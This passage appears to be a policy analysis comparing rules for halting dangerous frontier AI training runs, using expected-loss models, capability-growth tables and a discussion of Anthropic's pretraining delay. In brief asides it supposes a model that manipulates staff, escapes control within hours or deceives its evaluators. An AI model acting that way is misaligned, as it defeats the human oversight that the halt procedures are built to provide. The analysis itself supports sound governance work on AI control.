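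Under ratification, 56.8 percent of dangerous runs continue. The panel misses 10 percent, politicians reject a correct finding in 10.8 percent, and they never decide in the remaining 36 percent. Override eliminates only the missed halts caused by indecision, and it produces more mistaken halts. Over ten harmless runs, the chance of at least one mistaken halt is about 45 percent under override and 17 percent under ratification.

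To compare the designs, suppose that 20 percent of runs are really dangerous. With *M* for the harm of a missed halt and *F* for the harm of a mistaken one, as before, the expected loss per run is

0.1136*M* + 0.0144*F* under ratification, and

0.0416*M* + 0.0464*F* under override.

On these numbers, override has the lower loss if a missed halt is more than about 0.44 times as bad as a mistaken one. Someone who thinks a missed halt is only half as bad should therefore still prefer override.

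The figure of 0.44 does not depend on the politicians at all. If *d* is the share of runs that are dangerous, override is better whenever

*M* / *F* > (1 − *d*)*f* / (*dp*),

and *q*, *r* and *s* have dropped out. Both designs give the same result whenever the politicians decide, so only the cases in which they don't can favor one over the other. In those cases the panel's finding is the only evidence anyone has acted on. In the example, a finding means a 69 percent chance that the danger is real, and the question is whether that is enough to stop training.

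The same calculation set the panel's cutoff. If a legislature chose that cutoff, every finding already meets the legislature's own standard for a halt, so it would be inconsistent to let findings lapse when it is too busy to vote. Ratification makes more sense for legislators who don't trust the panel to apply the cutoff honestly.

It also makes more sense if politicians are more likely to stay silent when a finding is wrong. Suppose they ignore 60 percent of false alarms but only 20 percent of correct findings, perhaps because they hear privately when the evidence is weak. The critical ratio then triples, from 0.44 to 1.33. The IAEA's record gives little support for this assumption, because most of the governments behind the Board's long silence over Iran believed the finding.

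### How the result changes with the inputs

| Change from the example | Ratification stops (dangerous / harmless runs) | Override stops (dangerous / harmless runs) | Override is better if *M* / *F* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% / 1.8% | 79% / 5.8% | 0.44 |
| Politicians seldom fail to act (*q* = 0.1) | 65% / 2.7% | 74% / 3.7% | 0.44 |
| Politicians usually fail to act (*q* = 0.8) | 14% / 0.6% | 86% / 8.6% | 0.44 |
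| Politicians can't tell real danger from false alarms (*r* = *s* = 0.5) | 27% / 3.0% | 63% / 7.0% | 0.44 |
| Less reliable experts (*p* = 0.6, *f* = 0.3) | 29% / 5.4% | 53% / 17% | 2.0 |
| Only 5% of runs are dangerous | 43% / 1.8% | 79% / 5.8% | 2.1 |
| Less reliable experts, and only 5% dangerous | 29% / 5.4% | 53% / 17% | 9.5 |

The bottom row is the best case for ratification. If dangerous runs are rare and the panel's tests are poor, most findings are false alarms, and even a legislator who thought a missed halt nine times as bad as a mistaken one would narrowly prefer to wait for a vote. These conditions are plausible, given how heavily capability tests rely on proxies. Investing in better tests might therefore do more to justify an automatic halt than any argument about democratic procedure.

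If the politicians always decide (*q* = 0), both designs stop a dangerous run with probability *pr* (0.72 in the example) and a harmless one with probability *fs* (0.03). The choice of default would therefore be unimportant under an arrangement that could force a vote on every finding. But *q* is unlikely to be zero, because neither Congress nor a council of states whose members may stay away can reliably bind itself to vote.

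Political review makes halts more accurate only if *r* exceeds *s*. If *r* = *s*, politicians cancel justified and mistaken halts in equal proportion, and a halt that survives is no more likely to be justified than one they never reviewed. In the example, *r* exceeds *s*, and with *q* = 0 their review raises the share of halts that are justified from 69 to 86 percent. They could achieve this by questioning the panel about doubtful transcripts, but not by asking which company is doing the training. If they protected a favored company whether or not its model was dangerous, *r* and *s* would both fall for that company.

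Political review can make decisions more accurate overall and still do more harm than good, because it also cancels some justified halts. In the example, letting the experts decide alone has the lowest expected loss if a missed halt is more than about 1.56 times as bad as a mistaken one. Override is best between 0.44 and 1.56, and ratification between 0.17 and 0.44. Below 0.17, never halting is best. If a missed halt is nine times as bad, override would match the experts only if politicians cancelled about one justified halt in a hundred while still cancelling a fifth of the mistaken ones. Anyone who accepts a ratio that high and still wants a political stage has to justify it on grounds of accountability.

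Adding a second political body strengthens whichever effect the rule already has. If a second body with the same probabilities also has to approve a halt, as the Security Council does after the IAEA Board, the chance of stopping a dangerous run falls from 43 to 21 percent. If both bodies have to agree to cancel a halt, as both chambers of Congress do, the chance of stopping a dangerous run rises from 79 to 89 percent, and the chance of a mistaken halt from 5.8 to 8.2 percent. These figures assume that the two bodies err independently. When one party controls both chambers, the second chamber changes these chances less.

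The model also holds *p* and *q* fixed, though they probably depend on the design. Politicians would probably act more often under override than under ratification, because the company wants an override vote and will lobby hard for it, while the public that wants a ratification vote is more scattered. The panel might also hesitate to issue a finding that stops a run immediately, as the WHO seems to have hesitated over Ebola. But override would stop fewer dangerous runs than ratification only if this hesitation lowered *p* from 0.9 to below 0.49.

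### How far capabilities advance during a delay

Under ratification, even a halt that politicians approve comes late. One way to gauge this delay is against the *time horizon* of AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organization that tests advanced models, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system is predicted to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. For models released since 2024, the doubling time has been closer to three and a half months.

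If capability doubles every *D* months, then over a delay of *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*D*).

Progress may have sped up again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That finding used a different index of capability, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The last column below is therefore a guess at what another halving of the doubling time would mean.

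| Delay | Where a delay of this length occurs | *D* = 7 months | *D* = 3.5 months | *D* = 1.75 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Vote to stop a chemical weapons inspection | 1.002 | 1.003 | 1.007 |
| 30 days | Emergency limits in the MIRI draft | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Six months | Notice before an ozone adjustment | 1.8 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 22 months | From the first report on Iran to a finding | 8.8 | 78 | 6,100 |

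If the best AI systems can now complete an eight-hour task, and that length doubles every three and a half months, they could complete a task of almost ten hours after 30 days and one of 26 hours after six months. After 22 months, they could complete a task of about 620 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, but if it roughly holds, a model under review for 22 months would be obsolete before the vote.

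The growth factors are more robust than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve, according to a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR already considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable in the spring of 2026.

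The same growth factor can mean different increases in difficulty or danger. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they are a poor guide to when a model could help someone make a pathogen.

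Naam (2026) raises a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares estimates extrapolated from METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as those AI could handle inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. If real work is the better guide, the seven-month column may be closer to the truth, and a 30-day delay would matter less than the faster trends imply. But even in that column, capability nearly doubles in six months.

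Expert testing also causes delay. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, though the test runs themselves should take about a day. The rest of the time is spent fixing broken infrastructure and faulty tasks and checking for cheating. At a doubling time of three and a half months, capability grows by about 10 percent during two weeks of testing, compared with 0.3 percent during a 12-hour vote. Cutting a treaty's voting deadline from five days to 12 hours would save less time than making its evaluators a week faster.

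For a single run, it is better to compare the delay with the training time that remains. If the run in the hypothetical case lasts four months and the evaluators test the model after two, a 30-day deliberation lets the company complete half of the remaining training. A six-month procedure would end about four months after the company finished training the model.

### Provisional halts and expiry dates

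Under a provisional halt, training stops while politicians decide, whereas under ratification it continues. If the halt lapses without a vote, however, the final result is the same as under ratification. In the example, a 30-day halt would at first stop 90 percent of dangerous runs and 10 percent of harmless ones. After the deadline, only 43 percent of dangerous runs and 1.8 percent of harmless ones would still be stopped.

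A longer provisional period gives politicians more time to act. Suppose the chance that they have not yet decided falls at a steady rate, to 40 percent after 30 days.

| Length of provisional halt | No decision by the deadline | Dangerous runs still stopped afterwards | Harmless runs still stopped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 65% | 25% | 1.0% |
| 30 days | 40% | 43% | 1.8% |
| 60 days | 16% | 60% | 2.5% |
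| 90 days | 6% | 67% | 2.8% |

Lengthening the period from 30 to 60 days keeps another 17 percent of dangerous runs stopped. Lengthening it from 60 to 90 adds only 7 percent and can delay a harmless run by another month. On these assumptions, about 60 days looks reasonable. But legislatures rarely work at a steady rate and often decide just before a deadline, which would make a shorter period less harmful than the table suggests.

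Deadlock is a more serious problem, because some politicians will want the deadline to pass. A member who prolongs the debate or helps to prevent a quorum may end the halt without casting a vote. In a council of two, one government can do this alone, as it could with the thirty-day limits in the MIRI draft. So *q* depends partly on what members choose to do, and a rule that ends the halt when the council fails to decide will tend to make deadlock more common.

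A law could make this harder by extending the halt automatically whenever the body lacks a quorum, and by counting only its sitting days toward the deadline. It could also require the panel to test the model again before the deadline, and let the halt lapse only if the panel no longer finds the trigger met. That would rightly bring the procedure close to an ordinary override, because evidence that justified stopping training on day 1 still justifies it on day 61 unless someone has found a flaw in the evidence or fixed the danger.

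The argument for expiry is that a halt without an end date may never end. A panel that lifts a halt too early could be blamed for a disaster, but few people would notice the benefits lost by lifting it too late, which may help to explain how a mistaken ban like the one on cyclamate can last for decades. Renewal votes address this, but the default matters even more for them than for the first vote, because its effect compounds. If a halt needs approval at each of three votes, and each vote has the example's probabilities, only 10 percent of dangerous runs are still stopped after the third vote. If the halt instead continues unless politicians cancel it, 61 percent of dangerous runs are still stopped, along with about 2 percent of harmless ones.

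Three chances to cancel therefore do better here than a single vote to approve, which stops 43 percent of dangerous runs and 1.8 percent of harmless ones. But companies with harmless models may have to wait through one or more rounds. The calculation assumes that each vote is independent of the others. Politicians who protected a company in March would probably protect it again in May, so the later votes would correct fewer mistakes.

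### More senior approval for longer pauses

A procedure can also start with a very short halt and require more authority to extend it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes this for a scenario in which the US government runs a single project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once through a designated contact. The contact would not interact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

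The person who stopped the run might then have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the teams found the threat credible, it would go to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. The board, made up of technical experts, would decide whether to resume the run or extend the pause. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

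The formula for the panel's cutoff shows why it can make sense to give a junior employee this power. If a missed halt is nine times as bad as a mistaken halt of 60 days, a 60-day halt is justified only when the chance of danger is at least 10 percent. A mistaken one-day halt does roughly a sixtieth as much harm, so a 0.2 percent chance would be enough, provided that a day's examination would reveal the danger in time to extend the halt.

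Hastings-Woodhouse recognizes that someone could use the power for sabotage. Under an alternative design, staff could only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. Even a quick review would be too slow if a model could escape control within hours, a possibility Hastings-Woodhouse considers speculative but hard to rule out. Letting staff pause training immediately, with senior approval after an hour, seems the better compromise, since an hour of lost training is a small loss even if it happens several times a year.

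A deadlocked board could still leave it unclear whether training should resume after a pause. A pause needs increasingly senior approval to continue, which suggests that it ends if nobody gives that approval. But before training resumes, the technical teams also have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. That requirement suggests that training stays stopped while the board disagrees. The proposal avoids this conflict at its planned checkpoints, such as before a run begins and before the project uses a new model internally, because the project can't pass one unless a supermajority of the board votes to allow it.

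Another way to avoid relying on a timely vote is to stop at the same point for every model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines a frontier AI law with a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. During the waiting period, *p* and *f* both equal 1, because the rule catches every dangerous model and delays every harmless one. No one has to accuse a company to start the period, and experts have a fixed time to test the model before politicians face any decision. However, the rule restricts how a company uses a finished model, so it would not stop a training run partway.

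### What a halt costs

After a mistaken halt, the company can resume training from a saved copy, so the immediate loss is idle hardware. If a run uses 100,000 chips that would each rent for $2 an hour, leaving them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over 30 days. If the company could use 80 percent of them to serve paying customers, the 30-day loss would fall to about $29 million.

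AI Futures Project's proposed temporary pause would let companies keep earning money, but the group sees such a pause only as a stopgap. It warns that companies might stockpile training data for use after the pause, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Letting companies earn money during a halt reduces their losses if the halt is mistaken, but it can also leave them ready to catch up quickly afterwards.

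How much rivals gain from a halt depends on who has to stop. A company that stops alone for 30 days falls 30 days behind its competitors, and a less careful competitor may reach the same trigger anyway. If every American company stops, the main concern is China. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, so this concern is a weak objection to a 60-day halt but a strong one to a 22-month halt. The harm also rises unevenly, because losing a few weeks may change very little until the lead is nearly gone, when losing a few more would put a rival ahead.

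Amodei thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because rivals are making progress and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also cites the great benefits of AI, which a pause would delay, and his belief that companies can build it safely. Part of the harm from delay would fall on patients waiting for a treatment that AI helps discover, and would not appear in the company's accounts. Still, he thinks the government should be able to block dangerous training runs through a well-defined process. His objections to stopping the whole field are much weaker when applied to halting one run for which experts have found specific evidence of danger.

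*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading when the company announced a voluntary delay in November 2026. This is weak evidence that investors tolerate delays, because Amodei announced several other things in the same essay, and investors could see a voluntary delay as a sign of strength. They might react quite differently if the government ordered one.

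### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed *pretraining* its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give itself time to improve its alignment work and its security against model theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident led to the decision. The delay also took staff away from building models, as the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay therefore resembles a self-imposed provisional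 halt that depends on a test of progress instead of ending automatically.

In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, AI Futures Project estimates from its modeling that Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The gain is probably small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its scientists can keep improving their methods, and the January run can use whatever they learn in the meantime. By this estimate, gaining one day requires delaying pretraining by two to three weeks.

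The same group thinks that Amodei's waiting periods would do more. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. If it kept to this while AI took over AI research, the group expects that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For a 60-to-90-day period, the median delays are about 2 months for the research and 3.5 to 5 months for the white-collar work, on the generous assumption that the period started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that a short restriction on research with every new model gains more time than a longer delay to one training run.

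The estimate for pretraining suggests that a mistaken halt does less harm, since a company that loses six weeks of pretraining may lose only a few days of progress, plus the cost of its idle chips. That favors override. But the estimate also suggests that a justified halt is less valuable if the danger lies in abilities that the next run will soon produce anyway. If nine out of ten dangers that a halt prevents come back in this way, only a tenth of *M* is at stake, and the ratio at which override becomes better than ratification rises from 0.44 to 4.4.

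A short halt can still be very valuable if people use it to fix something. Six weeks may be enough to secure a data center against theft, remove dangerous material from the training data or find out why a model has been deceiving its evaluators. The benefit then comes from the repair, and it doesn't matter much that the industry as a whole has slowed by only a few days. To slow the industry, the order would have to cover research as well as pretraining, and inspectors would need to see how a company uses its strongest models from day to day.
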